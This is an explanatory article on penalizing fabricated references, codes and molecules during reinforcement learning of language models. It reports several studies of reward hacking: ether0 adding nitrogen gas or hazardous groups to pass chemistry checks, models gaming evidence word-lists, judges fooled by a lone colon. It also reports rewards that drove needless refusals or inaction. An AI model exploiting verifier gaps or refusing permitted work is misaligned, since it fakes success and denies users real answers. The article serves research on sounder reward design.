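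One experiment compared reward designs on chains of file operations that a model with 4 billion parameters initially completed about 8% of the time. When only the outcome was rewarded, 65% of training steps produced no update because every rollout had failed with the same reward. Adding penalties for breaking rules and credits for completing required steps reduced the share of steps without an update to 8%. Resampling to avoid groups with identical rewards reduced it only to 54%, and generated 5.6 times as many rollouts as it used.

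An existence penalty can also cover names outside the final answer. Suppose all four rollouts give the right dose of a drug, but two of them cite an article that does not exist. If the trainer also checks citations and subtracts 1 for an invented citation, the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0 instead of four ones, and the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Li and Shi call constraints like this outcome-neutral, meaning that breaking them doesn't affect whether the task succeeds. A reward based only on the outcome therefore can't teach the model to follow them.

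### Counting items, taking a share or voiding the reward

When an output contains several names, the trainer has to decide how to penalize the fabricated ones. The penalty can grow with the number of fabricated items or with their share of the list. Alternatively, a single fabricated item can replace the reward for the entire output with a fixed penalty.

| Output | Count | Share | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
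| 4 names, 1 fabricated | −1 | −0.25 | −1 |
| 4 names, 3 fabricated | −3 | −0.75 | −1 |
| 12 names, 3 fabricated | −3 | −0.25 | −1 |

A penalty that counts fabricated names scores each name separately, so the model should include a name if p(correct) exceeds L × p(fabricated). *MeasHalu* (Huang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of penalty to train models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters to extract measurements such as "up to 798 °C" from scientific papers. Two programs that recognise quantities check each extracted item, and the reward falls by a fixed amount for every item that neither program can read as a number or physical quantity. Other terms reward correct format and agreement with human annotations, and penalise items such as figure labels.

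GRPO with the full reward raised the 3-billion-parameter model's extraction score from 0.539 to 0.812 on a scale from 0 to 1. When Huang and colleagues removed only the fabrication penalty, the score fell at all three model sizes, which shows that such a penalty can improve accuracy. But the score measures agreement with the annotations and does not count fabrications. Huang and colleagues define fabrication to include values that are absent from the source text, yet the penalty's formula tests only whether an item has the form of a quantity. An invented "850 °C" would pass this test, and only the reward terms that compare the output with the annotations would catch it.

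A penalty based on the share of invented references is easier to escape, because the model can dilute three invented references by adding nine famous real ones. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, used a share-based penalty when training models to answer questions about images and to refuse risky requests. For each training image, a large model had listed the visible objects, people and actions, with about 19 entries on average. The reward fell with the share of content words in an answer that appeared in neither the reference answer nor this evidence list. If 5 of 20 content words appeared in neither, the answer lost 0.4 points. Answers that mentioned things on the evidence list earned a separate bonus of up to 0.75 points.

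The results were slightly worse than without these two terms. A larger model judged whether each answer was reward hacking, for instance a needless refusal or a generic reply that ignored the image. The rates on clear-cut questions were:

| Model size (billion parameters) | Without evidence terms | With evidence terms |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25.5% | 27.7% |
| 4 | 16.6% | 20.0% |
| 8 | 14.5% | 17.2% |
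| 32 | 11.9% | 14.1% |

With 320 test questions, each difference could be due to chance, but all four are in the same direction. Yao and colleagues explain that a model can satisfy the word check by mentioning listed objects without using them in its answer. They added the bonus and the penalty together, so the penalty may not be the cause, but mentioning more listed objects both increases the bonus and dilutes the penalty. The evidence list was also a poor standard for what exists, since any true detail missing from both it and the reference answer counted as made up. On a different task, answering questions about charts, they replaced the word lists with a large model's judgment of whether the image supported the answer, and the hacking rate fell from 10.0% to 8.5%.

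A gate can't be diluted, but it makes every additional name risky. Suppose the reward is the share of five gold items that the model finds, and any fabricated item turns the whole reward into −1. A model with four correct items has a reward of 0.8. A fifth item raises it by 0.2 if correct and lowers it by 1.8 if invented, so adding the item raises the expected reward only if it is more than nine times as likely to be correct as invented. A gate also gives a slightly bad list the same reward as a terrible one. If a model writes lists of ten references and invents each with a probability of 30%, 97% of the lists will contain at least one fabrication. In a group of four, all four lists will fail the gate 89% of the time, and the model will get no credit for inventing fewer references than before.

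In *RecoAtlas*, Aouali, Vasile and colleagues (2026) use a gate to train shopping assistants at the advertising company Criteo. The assistant receives a request such as "I want to become a guitarist", searches a catalogue of tens of thousands of products and writes a report recommending three to seven of them. A report is invalid and earns −1 if it contains a product that isn't in the catalogue or that didn't come up in the assistant's searches. Duplicates, the wrong number of products and bad formatting also make it invalid. Valid reports earn either the share of the gold products they contain or a score between 0 and 1 from a learned judge.

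The untrained model, Qwen3-8B, already produced valid reports every time on both test catalogues, so the gate had no errors to remove. This fits the finding of Born and colleagues that models almost never invent codes when they can pick from search results. After training on clothing, the results were:

| Reward for valid reports | Gold products found | Valid reports |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 1.11% | 100% |
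| Share of gold products | 1.30% | 99.95% |
| Learned judge | 1.95% | 95.15% |

With the learned judge, nearly 5% of reports became invalid despite the penalty of −1. When Aouali and colleagues tested the same model on musical instruments, validity fell further, to 92.65%. A model they trained on musical instruments with a learned judge stayed valid at least 99.7% of the time on both catalogues, so learned judges don't always cause this loss. Aouali and colleagues do not break down the invalid reports by cause, and many may have been duplicates or formatting errors rather than made-up products. The experiment can't show how much the gate helped because no training run left it out. It does show that a penalty larger than any possible reward does not guarantee valid output.

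### What an empty answer earns

Every reward with an existence penalty also assigns a value to giving no name at all, even if the trainer never thought about it. Aouali and colleagues give an empty shopping report −1 because it has the wrong number of products. The model gains nothing by returning an empty report, but it also can't leave out a doubtful product and has to fill the slot with a real one. In measurement extraction, a model that extracts nothing never incurs the fabrication penalty, so only the other reward terms encourage extraction.

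The image experiments show what can happen when a reward favors refusals too strongly. Yao and colleagues designed their first reward to encourage refusals, giving 2 points for refusing a borderline request and 0.5 for answering it, whatever the image showed. The smallest model's hacking rate was 42.6% on clear-cut questions. When they included borderline questions in training and testing, it was 48.1%, and the model also refused more often. Their next reward subtracted 0.1 points for refusing a borderline request, gave 0.25 for answering it, and added points for answers that matched the words of a reference answer. The two hacking rates fell to 25.5% and 30.6%. Because they changed the points for refusing and added the word-matching points at the same time, the experiment doesn't show how much the points for refusing mattered by themselves.

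### Whether a penalty teaches silence

Critics of penalties object that a model can avoid every fabrication by never naming anything. Group-relative training could gradually teach it to do this. On a question where every attempt fails, an abstention worth 0 gets a positive advantage and a fabrication gets a negative one, so the model abstains more. Once it abstains in every rollout, all rewards are equal and no update reverses the change. If the model also starts abstaining on questions it could have answered, it loses correct answers, and training cannot reinforce answers it no longer produces.

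Li and Shi call this the inaction trap. They attribute it to badly built rewards rather than to penalties as such, and give four rules for avoiding it. First, the penalty should fall on a specific act that a program can check, never on a lack of progress, because a model can avoid a penalty for unproductive moves by doing nothing. Second, the trainer should always keep the reward for the outcome alongside the penalty. Third, each penalty needs a matching credit for the correct act. Fourth, the model must already produce the correct act sometimes, if necessary after a few scripted demonstrations, and the check must be hard to game.

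Their clearest support comes from simulated administration and customer-service tasks with rules such as reading a file before changing it. Models rewarded only for the outcome solved the tasks but broke the rules in nearly every attempt. With the full recipe, models from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters kept their high success rates and almost never broke the rules. They took about as many actions as before, so they had not become passive. When Li and Shi kept the penalty but removed the credits and demonstrations, training no longer reliably produced models that both succeeded and followed the rules.

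They also trained a 4-billion-parameter model on TerminalBench, a set of tasks in which models type commands into a real computer system, and penalized destructive commands. The figures are averages over five runs:

| | Outcome reward only | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 12.2% | 9.7% |
| Violations per attempt | 3.71 | 0.66 |
| Productive commands per attempt | about 4 | about 13 |

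Violations fell by more than four fifths while the model did more useful work, so the penalty didn't work by making the model go silent. The difference in tasks solved is within the variation between runs. But Li and Shi acknowledge that the model solved too few tasks under either reward to show whether the penalty would make a capable model solve fewer.

Training also collapsed in two other experiments in the paper. In one, a 30-billion-parameter model wrote mathematical proofs that a program checked step by step. When the only signal was a penalty for invalid steps, success fell to essentially zero in all three runs. Adding a credit for progress fully restored success in one run, but the other two still collapsed. Three other signals, none of which included a penalty, worked in every run. In the second experiment, an airline service agent had to follow general rules, such as confirming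 before making a change, that had little to do with what the task rewarded. Within a few training steps, it stopped making risky changes at all. Rules drawn from the airline's policy avoided the collapse, but on average they did no better than the outcome reward alone.

An existence penalty is closer to the airline's rules than to the general ones, because correct names always exist, so avoiding invented names never means avoiding the right answer. It also fits the rule about checkable acts, since a lookup runs only when the model writes a name. This comparison is an inference, because none of these experiments penalized invented names. Li and Shi also directed a coding agent that planned, ran and wrote up the work, so replication by others would be valuable.

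The rule against training on the penalty alone is hard to follow on questions that the model never gets right. Even if a trainer includes a reward for correct answers in every run, that reward is the same for all rollouts on such a question. Li and Shi acknowledge that the penalty is then often the only signal left, and the easiest way to avoid it is to do nothing. These are also the questions for which a trainer wants the penalty.

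For names, though, declining to answer such questions may be the right result. An agent that does nothing has failed its task, but saying that it has no source to name is better than inventing one. The risk is that the model also starts declining questions it could answer. Whether this happens depends on how often training includes questions with both right and wrong attempts, where a correct answer still earns the highest advantage, and on whether the model can distinguish questions it can answer from those it can't.

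A penalty also can't teach the model the missing answers. Li and Shi trained an 8-billion-parameter model to fix software bugs that were far too hard for it. Its behaviour did not change when they rewarded only the outcome. When they added penalties and credits for its working habits, it ran tests much more often and mostly stopped repeating failed commands, but it still fixed essentially no bugs. Some of the increase in testing is unsurprising because the reward directly credited running tests. The fall in repeated errors is better evidence that training can improve behaviour without a single success. A penalty for made-up names would probably have a similar effect, with fewer inventions on hard questions but no more correct answers.

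Li and Shi also compared two ways of detecting violations, a fixed rule and the model's own judgment, with the same penalty for each. The model flagged every violation that the rule caught, but about 6% of its flags were wrong. Training with the rule resulted in 0.38 violations per attempt, while training with the model's own judgments resulted in 0.94 and no solved tasks. They attribute the worse result to the false flags, which suggests that an existence check that wrongly rejects real names could do similar harm.

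Supporting references are the hardest case for their rules. A model that gives the right dose earns the full reward whether it cites a real article or nothing at all. It loses a point if it cites an invented article, so the easiest way to avoid the penalty is to stop citing anything. By the third rule, the trainer should pair the penalty with a credit for citing real articles. But if the credit requires only that the article exists, the model can earn it by attaching a famous paper to every answer, even when the paper has nothing to do with the dose.

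## Looking names up in an authoritative list

A trainer who wants to penalize made-up names needs a program that looks up every name the model writes. The program works in five steps:

1. Extract the names from the output, such as the packages that a script imports or the entries in a reference list.
2. Put each name in standard form, so that differences in spelling don't affect the result.
3. Search the authoritative list.
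4. Decide whether the name counts as real, fabricated or unresolved.
5. Cache the result, which means storing it for the next time the same name comes up.

Names are easy to extract from code because import lines have a fixed form, but the imported name is not always the package's name. A Python script that imports cv2 needs a package called opencv-python, and a script that imports json needs no package because json comes with Python. The program therefore needs a table that maps imports to packages. References in running text are harder to extract. If the model writes one in a form that the program doesn't recognize, the program never looks it up, and the model isn't penalized if the reference is invented. Trainers can prevent this by requiring a fixed format for references and treating anything else as an error.

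Each domain has its own standard form for names. The Python Package Index ignores capital letters and treats hyphens, underscores and dots in a name as the same character. DOIs ignore capitals too, and writers often put a web address in front of them. Chemists write molecules in SMILES, a notation that spells out atoms and bonds as a line of text. The same molecule can have several spellings, so CCO and OCC both mean ethanol. Unless the program converts every molecule to one agreed spelling, it will reject real molecules that the model and the list spell differently.

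A search can also fail for reasons unrelated to the name, such as a server not responding. If the program counts that as "not found", the model loses reward for a real name. It is safer to try again, or to leave the name out of the score.

Caching matters because training needs so many lookups. If each rollout in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training had contained five references, a verifier would have had to check about 27 million references. A cache avoids looking up the same name repeatedly, but it also keeps returning any wrong result it has stored, so a "not found" should expire fairly soon in case somebody adds the name to the list.

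### Exact matches for codes and packages

For medical codes and software packages, the program can keep the whole list in memory and look for an identical entry. ICD-10-CM's codes take up only a few megabytes. The search makes no errors, so any mistake comes from the list or the conversion to standard form.

The trainer has to choose a list that matches what the model should learn. ICD-10-CM includes headings such as E11, for type 2 diabetes, which American hospitals cannot bill without further digits. A list of all codes accepts E11, but a list of billable codes rejects it. Retired codes raise the same problem, since a code that is inactive today may have been correct on the date of the hospital note.

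SNOMED CT's check digit helps here because it doesn't depend on the edition. A number with the wrong check digit can't be a valid code in any edition, past or future. A number with the right check digit that is missing from the table may be invented, or it may be a new code or one from a country's own extension of the vocabulary. A trainer could give the full penalty in the first case and a smaller one, or none, in the second. Since models usually get the check digit of an invented code wrong, very few invented codes would escape the full penalty, at least until a model learned to compute check digits.

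### Bloom filters

Some lists are too large to search quickly in full. Catalogues of chemicals for sale contain hundreds of millions of entries, and querying the web for every molecule would slow training. A Bloom filter solves this by storing a compact trace of each entry instead of the entry itself.

The filter is a long row of bits, all 0 at the start, together with several hash functions that each turn any text into a position in the row. To store a name, the program computes the name's positions and sets those bits to 1. To look a name up, it computes the positions the same way and reads the bits. If any of them is 0, the name was never stored, because storing it would have set that bit to 1. If all of them are 1, the name is probably on the list, but storing other names may have set those bits instead.

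Suppose there are three hash functions. One stored name sets bits 2, 5 and 11, and another sets bits 3, 5 and 8. An invented name with positions 2, 3 and 9 fails because bit 9 is still 0, but one with positions 2, 3 and 8 passes because the two stored names have already set all three bits. A stored name always passes because the program never sets a bit back to 0.

The size of the filter determines how often invented names pass:

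M = −N ln(ε) / (ln 2)²

Here M is the number of bits, N the number of stored names and ε the false-positive rate, the share of unlisted names that the filter accepts. For ten million names and a rate of 0.1%, ln(ε) is about −6.91 and (ln 2)² about 0.48, so M is about 144 million bits, or 18 megabytes. If each name were 40 characters long, the plain list would take 400 megabytes. Lowering the rate to 0.01% increases the filter's size to only 24 megabytes. The formula assumes the best number of hash functions, which is about ten for a rate of 0.1%.

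White, one of the chemists behind ether0, also co-developed molbloom, a free program that applies this method to molecules. According to the documentation on Ecosyste.ms' *molbloom* page, a lookup takes about 500 nanoseconds and the program uses about 100 megabytes of memory, or 2 gigabytes for all of ZINC20, a public database of compounds for sale. "False" means that the molecule is not purchasable, while "True" means only that it may be, with a measured error rate of 0.03%. The documentation recommends a proper query of the database before ordering. A smaller included catalogue has an error rate of 1%. By default, molbloom also checks a separate list of common chemicals such as water and ether, presumably because a catalogue of specialized compounds could omit them.

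This kind of error suits an existence penalty fairly well, because the filter sometimes accepts an invented name but never makes the model lose reward for a real name in the catalogue. That matters because false alarms may have spoiled training in Li and Shi's experiment with violation checks. A "false" result is still only as reliable as the catalogue, though. A compound that a supplier started selling last month is purchasable, but the filter will reject it until someone rebuilds the filter.

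A Bloom filter also repeats its mistakes, so an invented name that passes once will pass whenever the model writes it, and training could reinforce it. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a model that tries 1,000 different inventions has a 63% chance of finding at least one that passes. It cannot do this on purpose, because the hash functions scatter similar names across the row, so the model can't predict which invention will pass next.

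Bloom filters can also check quotations. In Quote-Tuning (2024), Zhang, Marone and colleagues tested whether passages in a model's output appeared word for word in a trusted collection of text, then trained the model to produce outputs with more such passages. The share of text it quoted word for word rose by 55% to 130% relative to the untuned model. This was an early use of a membership test as a training signal, but the test does not check whether a quotation is relevant to the question.

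### Approximate matches for references

Requiring an exact match is too strict for references, because both people and models abbreviate titles, leave out subtitles and spell authors' names differently. One team rewarded a model for citing real papers, and checked the citations with a pipeline based on CheckIfExist, a tool for checking reference lists. The pipeline first tries the DOI. Then it searches by title and author in CrossRef, where most scholarly publishers register their DOIs, and in OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research publications. It scores how closely each candidate resembles the reference, giving the title the most weight, and treats a score of 70 or more as a match.

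The effect of such a score is easiest to see with made-up weights. Suppose the scale runs from 0 to 100, and the title counts for 75% and the authors for 25%:

| Reference | Title match | Author match | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real paper, subtitle missing | 80 | 100 | 85 | Accepted |
| Real title, invented authors | 100 | 0 | 75 | Accepted |
| Invented title close to a real one, half the authors right | 80 | 50 | 72.5 | Accepted |
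| Real paper cited under a translated title | 40 | 100 | 55 | Rejected |

With a threshold of 80, the program would reject the second and third references and still accept the first. It would also reject more real papers with badly remembered titles. No threshold gets all four right, because the real paper with a translated title matches its own record less closely than an invented reference matches a record.

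The second row matters most in practice because models often add invented co-authors to real papers. If the score depends mainly on the title, nearly all such references will pass, which is reasonable if the trainer regards them as ordinary errors. A trainer who follows Naboulsi and treats a real title with another work's authors as a fabrication would need a separate minimum score for the authors.

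Checking the DOI first saves time, but a working DOI may belong to a different paper. If the program checks only that the DOI works, it will accept an invented title. A model could then earn the reward by memorizing a few real DOIs and attaching them to any reference. To prevent this, the program has to compare the title in the DOI's record with the title in the reference.

The citation verifier has a reported false-positive rate of 0%, meaning that it accepted no fake references in its test. But the test included only 47 references, of which at most 12 were fake. A verifier that let through 20% of fakes would still have about a 7% chance of catching all 12, and even a true rate of 22% is compatible with the result at the usual 95% confidence level. The test also predates any attempt to beat the verifier. A model in training produces a great many references and learns from those that pass,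 so the fakes it ends up producing may be quite unlike the ones in the test.

### Chemicals that a laboratory can buy

Narayanan and colleagues built lookups into the training of ether0, a 24-billion-parameter model trained on 640,730 chemistry problems. In the retrosynthesis problems, the model gets a target molecule and has to propose a single reaction that produces it. The verifier looks up every reactant in a Bloom filter of manufacturers' catalogues. A separate model, the Molecular Transformer, predicts the reaction's product, and the prediction has to match the target. The reward is 1 if the answer passes both tests and has the right format, and 0 otherwise. An answer with a made-up reactant therefore gets no reward, but it gets no extra penalty either.

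The questions were written by combining building blocks from one supplier's catalogue using standard reaction templates. The answers were checked against the much larger ZINC20, so that the model could also earn the reward with routes the question writers hadn't thought of. Checking against a larger list is a simple way to reject fewer good answers, and it works wherever that list is as trustworthy as the smaller one.

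The rule that every reactant must be for sale was not their first choice. Andrew White co-founded FutureHouse, the research organization that developed ether0. White (2025) announced a 3,500-word essay on writing reward functions for chemistry without reward hacking, and he also tells the story in Latent Space's *Automating Science*, a podcast interview. The team tightened the rule several times because the model kept finding ways around it:

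| Rule for the reactants | What the model did |
|---|---|
| No check | Took the target, removed one atom and proposed buying the result |
| At least one must be for sale | Added nitrogen gas, which is for sale but plays no part in the reaction |
| One that is for sale must take part in the reaction | Added a common acid that moves a single atom |

White then built the catalogue and the Bloom filter so that the verifier could check every reactant quickly enough for training. The team had been lenient at first because, as he explains in the Latent Space interview, chemists sometimes order custom-made compounds, and a strict rule would reject some workable reactions. However, the model used that leniency for something else. A reward for citing at least one real paper would have the same flaw, since a model could cite one famous article and invent the rest.

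The model still had successful attempts to learn from, though a strict rule could have left it with none. In an early experiment, Narayanan and colleagues trained a model on retrosynthesis without worked examples, and it went from no successes to correct answers. The *ether0* announcement (Narayanan, Braza and colleagues, 2025) describes a task on which accuracy stayed at 0% for about 100 training steps, until the model happened to get some answers right and began to improve.

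The lookup checks only whether the reactants are for sale. The reward relies on the Molecular Transformer to predict whether they would produce the target, and those predictions are often wrong. On the reaction problems that Narayanan and colleagues had set aside for testing, the Molecular Transformer predicted 64.1% of the products correctly, while ether0 reached 70% after seeing 46,000 training examples. The Molecular Transformer may do better on the retrosynthesis targets, which came from standard reaction templates. Still, a model can in principle earn the reward by proposing purchasable reactants that the predictor wrongly expects to produce the target, and the lookup would not catch the error.

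### Molecules that nobody has made

Other problems ask ether0 to design a molecule, for instance one with the formula C27H37N3O4 or one that dissolves better than a given compound. A list of known molecules would be useless here because it would reject every new one, and chemists want the model to produce new molecules. But a verifier that checks only the formula accepts any arrangement with the right number of each atom, including many that no chemist could make.

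Narayanan and colleagues therefore look up a molecule's parts. They collected molecules that chemists had evidently made, for example because a database recorded at least one laboratory test of them. From these molecules they extracted a list of ring structures and a list of fragments, where a fragment is an atom and everything up to two bonds away. They stored each list in its own Bloom filter. When ether0 proposes a molecule, the verifier splits it up in the same way and accepts it only if every ring and fragment is on the lists. The verifier also checks that each atom has a possible number of bonds.

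Narayanan and colleagues had first tried other tests, including hand-written rules, machine-learning models and a standard score of how drug-like a molecule is. The model they were training got around all of these. It added peroxides to reach the required number of oxygen atoms and hydrazines to make molecules more soluble, and both groups tend to make a compound unstable or hazardous. The lists of known parts worked better, and the team calls them essential for getting plausible molecules.

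The paper also describes the test as relatively conservative, because a single fragment missing from the list makes a molecule fail. Suppose each fragment of a new molecule that chemists could make has a 1% chance of being missing. A molecule with 30 different fragments would then fail 26% of the time. The test rejected many answers during training in two kinds of task, completing a partial molecule and matching a formula, but the paper doesn't show how many a chemist would have accepted.

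A list of known parts records only what chemists have made so far, so it will treat a real discovery as an error. In its early attempts, the model kept stringing nitrogen atoms together, and White told his colleagues that compounds with six nitrogens were impossible. Then a paper in *Nature* reported that chemists had made one. In the Latent Space interview, White describes the compound as extremely unstable and says the model was only reward hacking. He was probably right to keep such answers out of the reward.

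Even with the test in place, the model found shortcuts among the permitted parts, using far too many nitro groups, which are common in chemistry but undesirable in drugs. For the last 50 steps of training, Narayanan and colleagues gave an extra point to correct answers that avoided nitro groups, peroxides, hydrazines and a few other features. A correct answer with a nitro group still received 1 point, because they didn't want to mark it as wrong, while a correct answer without any of these features received 2.

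Looking up each part separately would not work for references. An invented reference is usually a false combination of real parts, such as a journal that exists, an author who works in the field and a plausible year. The test suits molecular design, where the goal is a new combination of known parts, but it would accept the references that a trainer wants to penalize.

None of ether0's checks covered the reasoning before the answer. Narayanan and colleagues observed that this reasoning increasingly contained made-up chemicals as training went on. They also reported in their announcement that the model coined words such as "reductamol", which appeared around step 50 and then became a regular part of its vocabulary. Removing bad reasoning from the examples used between two rounds of training raised test scores by a few percentage points.

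### Real names that the lookup rejects

A lookup can reject a real name for several reasons. The list may not cover that kind of item, as indexes of journal articles leave out many book chapters, theses and reports. It may have the item under another name, for example if a package was renamed or a paper first appeared as a preprint with a different title. The trainer's copy of the list may also be out of date, so a lookup in a January copy will reject packages and papers that first came out in February.

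Using the live list fixes the last problem but creates others. The verifier may accept a name one week and reject it the next, so the same output earns different rewards. Worse, a live package index includes any invented name that an attacker has since registered. A copy saved on a fixed date is easier to justify, as long as the questions don't require anything newer.

How much these errors matter depends on the size of the penalty. Suppose each reference earns 1 if the verifier accepts it and −*L* if the verifier rejects it. If the verifier wrongly rejects a share *b* of real references, a real reference earns on average

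(1 − b) − L × b

With b = 7.7% and L = 2, this is 0.923 − 0.154, or about 0.77. Each wrongful rejection lowers the reward by 3 points, because the model loses the point it should have had and also receives the 2-point penalty. At the same error rate, a larger penalty lowers the average further. With L = 10, a real reference would get only 0.15 on average.

If the verifier wrongly rejects some real references, the model needs to be more certain that a reference is real before citing it is worthwhile. Assume that citing nothing earns 0 and that the verifier catches every fake. With L = 2 and a verifier that also accepts every real reference, citing has a positive expected reward when the reference is more than 67% likely to be real. If the verifier wrongly rejects 7.7% of real references (b = 7.7%), the threshold rises to 72%. If it wrongly rejected a third of them, even citing a reference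 that was certain to be real would have an expected reward of 0.

An average rate can hide large differences between fields. In a 2026 study of fake citations, researchers could not verify 9.37% of legal citations, compared with 0.10% and 0.15% in the two other domains. Models or authors probably don't invent legal sources sixty to ninety times as often. Court decisions usually have no DOI, and lawyers cite them by volume and page of a law report, so an index of research publications will miss many of them. Some of the 9.37% may well be fabricated, but the lookup can't show how many.

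If all of these legal citations were real and a trainer treated them as fabricated with L = 2, the average loss would be 0.28 points per citation in law and less than 0.005 in the other domains. GRPO compares rollouts on the same question, so a rollout that cites the right court decision would score lower than one that cites a loosely related law review article with a DOI, and the model would learn to cite what the index covers.

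It makes sense to decide field by field how to score a name that the verifier can't find. Where the list is close to complete, as with medical codes, a missing name is strong evidence of invention and can receive the full penalty. Where the list has large gaps, the trainer needs stronger evidence, such as a DOI that belongs to a different paper, or a better list, such as a database of court decisions. Treating every missing name as unresolved, with a reward of 0, would avoid penalizing real names that aren't on the list, but the penalty would hardly ever apply, because most fabricated names can't be found either.

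### Whether the errors average out

Suppose the verifier also accepts a share *f* of fabricated references by mistake. A real reference earns 1 − b(1 + L) on average, and a fabricated one earns −L + f(1 + L). The difference between them is

(1 + L) × (1 − b − f)

With a perfect verifier, the difference is 1 + L. Random errors shrink the difference but don't reverse it as long as b + f is less than 1. With b = 7.7% and f = 0, the real reference keeps 92% of its advantage, and with f = 22% it would keep 70%. By this calculation, a mediocre verifier slows training but does little other harm.

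The individual updates can still be far off. If the verifier wrongly rejects one rollout in a group of 16 with one real reference each, that rollout gets an advantage of −3.87, the same as the single failure in the earlier group of 16, whatever the size of L. With b = 7.7%, the verifier wrongly rejects at least one reference in 72% of such groups. A model that no longer invents anything would therefore keep receiving updates that are only noise. If the errors are random, they cancel out over many groups. Trainers could also stop once the model no longer invents anything, or leave out GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

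In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) treat verifier errors as random and derive two corrections. The first adjusts the reward for both error rates. The second reweights the updates and needs only the rate at which the verifier rejects correct answers. In GRPO training on mathematics problems, both did better than no correction. However, the corrections need a reasonable estimate of the error rates, which a test with 47 references doesn't provide.

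Good scores after training with a poor verifier don't prove that the verifier's errors were harmless. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, with randomly assigned rewards. Its accuracy on a standard set of problems rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Models from other families often gained nothing. The Qwen model evidently already had abilities that almost any training of this kind would bring out. To find out whether a noisy existence check works, a trainer has to count made-up names before and after training, preferably in more than one family of models.

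The larger problem is that lookup errors are systematic. If a book is missing from the index, the verifier rejects it every time, so b is 100% for that book, whatever the average. Its real title always earns −*L*, and more training teaches the model more firmly not to cite it. Corrections based on an average rate can't fix this, because they treat the missing book like any other reference.

Accepting a bad answer is an even more dangerous error, because training rewards the model for exploiting it. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an extreme case in which learned judges often accepted answers containing only a colon or an opening phrase such as "Thought process:". A model trained against such a judge ended up producing little else. A lookup would reject a lone colon, but ether0 exploited one in much the same way with nitrogen gas. The catalogue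 correctly listed nitrogen as for sale, but the rule should not have counted it.

Bloom filter errors, by contrast, are probably too rare and too scattered to matter much. ether0's specialized training on retrosynthesis ran for 1,264 steps with 96 groups of four rollouts, or about 485,000 rollouts. If all of them had contained a made-up reactant, and the filter had molbloom's error rate of 0.0003, about 146 would have passed the check. Those would have earned a reward only if the predicted product also matched the target. The gaps in the rules, however, were present on every question, and the model could exploit them the same way each time.

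Trainers can watch for this by regularly sampling the names the verifier accepts and checking them by hand or against a second list. If the verifier's errors are random, the share of fakes among the accepted names should fall as the model makes up fewer names. If that share rises while the reward keeps improving, the model has probably found a gap in the check.

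## What a model learned when rewarded for citing real papers

The most direct test of penalizing nonexistent references is a 2026 Stanford University course project, Rushank Goyal's *Reducing Citation Hallucinations in Large Language Models*. Goyal trained two small models to answer medical questions and rewarded them for references that a program could find in scholarly indexes. The report was not peer reviewed, and Goyal trained each model with only one random seed, so a second run might produce different results.

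Goyal trained two open models from Meta, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B, using GRPO with four rollouts per question. The models had no search tool. Goyal hypothesized that they had already memorized many correct references, but that learning to predict the next word does not reward them for producing these instead of plausible inventions. The 1,479 training questions came from COVID-QA, a set of questions about COVID-19, and excluded those that needed only a yes, a date or a single number. For testing, each checkpoint (a saved version of a model) answered 40 other medical questions four times, giving 160 answers per checkpoint. The verifier was a Python version of the reference checker that Abbonato (2026) released in *CheckIfExist*.

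### The reward

R = (N_valid − 2 × N_invalid) / N − 0.1 × k / S

Here N is the number of references in the answer, N_valid and N_invalid are the numbers that pass and fail the check, S is the number of sentences, and k is the number without a citation. An answer with no references gets −1. Suppose an answer has eight references, two of which pass, and half of its sentences have no citation. Its reward is (2 − 12)/8 − 0.05 = −1.30.

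Goyal gave failed references double weight so that one fabrication would outweigh one real citation. In GRPO this has almost no effect. If v is the share of references that pass, the first part of the reward equals 3v − 2, and GRPO's scaling within the group cancels the 3 and the −2. Four answers with 0, 1, 2 and 3 valid references out of eight each get advantages of about −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34, whether a failed reference has a weight of 1, 2 or 10. The weight matters only relative to the small term for uncited sentences, or when one of the four answers cites nothing.

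The term for uncited sentences can also have a larger effect than its size suggests. If all references in all four answers fail, the answers differ only in this term, and dividing by the standard deviation turns tiny differences into full-sized advantages. The update then favours the answer that attaches its invented references to the most sentences.

### Results

| 8B model | References per answer | References that failed the check | Mean reward |
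|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 7.24 | 85.5% | −1.564 |
| Step 250 | 7.61 | 81.6% | −1.461 |
| Step 500 | 7.33 | 81.0% | −1.462 |
| Step 750 | 7.70 | 76.7% | −1.307 |
| Step 1,000 | 7.64 | 79.2% | −1.356 |
| Second run, step 1,000 | 7.64 | 77.8% | −1.326 |
| Second run, step 1,250 | 7.52 | 79.2% | −1.375 |
| Second run, step 1,479 | 7.72 | 79.7% | −1.408 |

The second run started from the checkpoint at step 750 and kept the learning rate, the size of each update, constant. In the first run, the rate fell steadily towards zero.

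At the best checkpoint, the share of references that Goyal counts as fabricated had fallen by 8.8 percentage points. The number of verified references in the 160 answers had risen from 168 to 287, but the number of failed references had fallen only from about 990 to about 945. Answers still averaged about six failed references each, with nearly two verified ones instead of one. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters and without this training did better than the trained 8B model, with 68.5% of its references failing.

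The improvement, as measured by the verifier, is probably real. The reward rose on 30 of the 40 questions, which would happen by luck about once in 900 tries if the reward on each question were equally likely to rise or fall. Every later checkpoint also did better than the untrained model, and the smaller model improved too, though less clearly. Goyal's estimate that such a gain had less than a one in 10,000 chance of arising by luck is too confident, because it treats the 160 answers as independent although they cover only 40 questions, and because Goyal picked the best of several checkpoints on the same questions.

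### References without DOIs

The model's behaviour changed most in the form of its references. Before training, 54% of them included a DOI, but at step 750 only 14% did. Goyal concludes that the model had learned to cite more carefully, since an invented DOI may lead to a different paper.

This change could also explain much of the improvement. The verifier rejects a reference whose DOI belongs to another paper, but it searches by title and author when the reference has no DOI. A reference to a real paper therefore fails if its DOI is wrong but can pass if the DOI is left out. In Goyal's example about irritable bowel syndrome, the untrained model gave eight references, all with DOIs, and six failed, four of them because of the DOI.

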